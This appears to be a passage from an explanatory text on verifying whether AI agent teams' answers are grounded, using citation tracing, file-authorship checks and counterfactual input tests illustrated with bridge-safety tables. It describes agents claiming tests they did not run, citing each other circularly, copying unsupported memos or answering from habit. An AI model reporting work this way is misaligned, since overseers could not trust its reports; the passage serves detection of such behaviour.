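One way to check for self-justifying answers is to trace each claim to its source. Srinivasan and colleagues used a rule that could serve as a starting point. Their annotating model could credit an agent with testing the program only if the agent had run it on real data and observed the results. Reading another agent's output file or completion report didn't count, and the annotating model had to quote the transcript as evidence.

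For groundedness, a relayed report is acceptable as long as someone at the other end did the test. We can therefore trace a whole transcript the way we filled in the empty answer table, with claims that come directly from a tool result at rank 1. Suppose a team's report on a bridge contains five claims:

| Claim | Source | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The deck has no cracks | A photograph | Yes |
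| 2. The bridge can carry 40 tonnes | A load test | Yes |
| 3. The heaviest lorry weighs 38 tonnes | Claim 4, from another agent | No |
| 4. The heaviest lorry weighs 38 tonnes | Claim 3, from another agent | No |
| 5. The bridge is safe for current traffic | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | No |

Claims 3 and 4 support each other, and the conclusion depends on them. The report would still pass a check that only counted citations, because every claim has a source.

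Tracing an answer also requires knowing who wrote each file. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a folder, as many coding agents do. When an agent opens a file there, the computer records a tool result, but the contents may be another agent's guess. The trace should then continue to whoever wrote the file.

A record of sources shows what an agent had available, but not what its answer depended on. To find that out, we have to change the inputs. Suppose a team receives a photograph of a bridge and a memo with an unsupported verdict. We could run it with each combination of two photographs and two memos, and see what its answer follows:

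| Photograph | Memo | Answer based on the photograph | Answer copied from the memo | Answer from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crack | "Safe" | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| No crack | "Unsafe" | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Crack | "Safe" | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Crack | "Unsafe" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

An ordinary test might include only the first row, where all three kinds of team give the right answer. Changing only the memo, much like changing the guess at a depth limit, would expose the copying team but not the team that calls every bridge safe. To expose that team, a tester would have to change the facts. Each combination would also need many runs, since Hao and colleagues found that 37 percent of disputed answers changed when the model merely reconsidered.

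Checking a claim that rests on reasoning means checking each step, as in the replay of the Go proofs. A program can do this for Go because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. For an argument in English, a person or another model has to decide whether a conclusion follows. A model's approval could be circular, like the assistant's answer in the steel debate.
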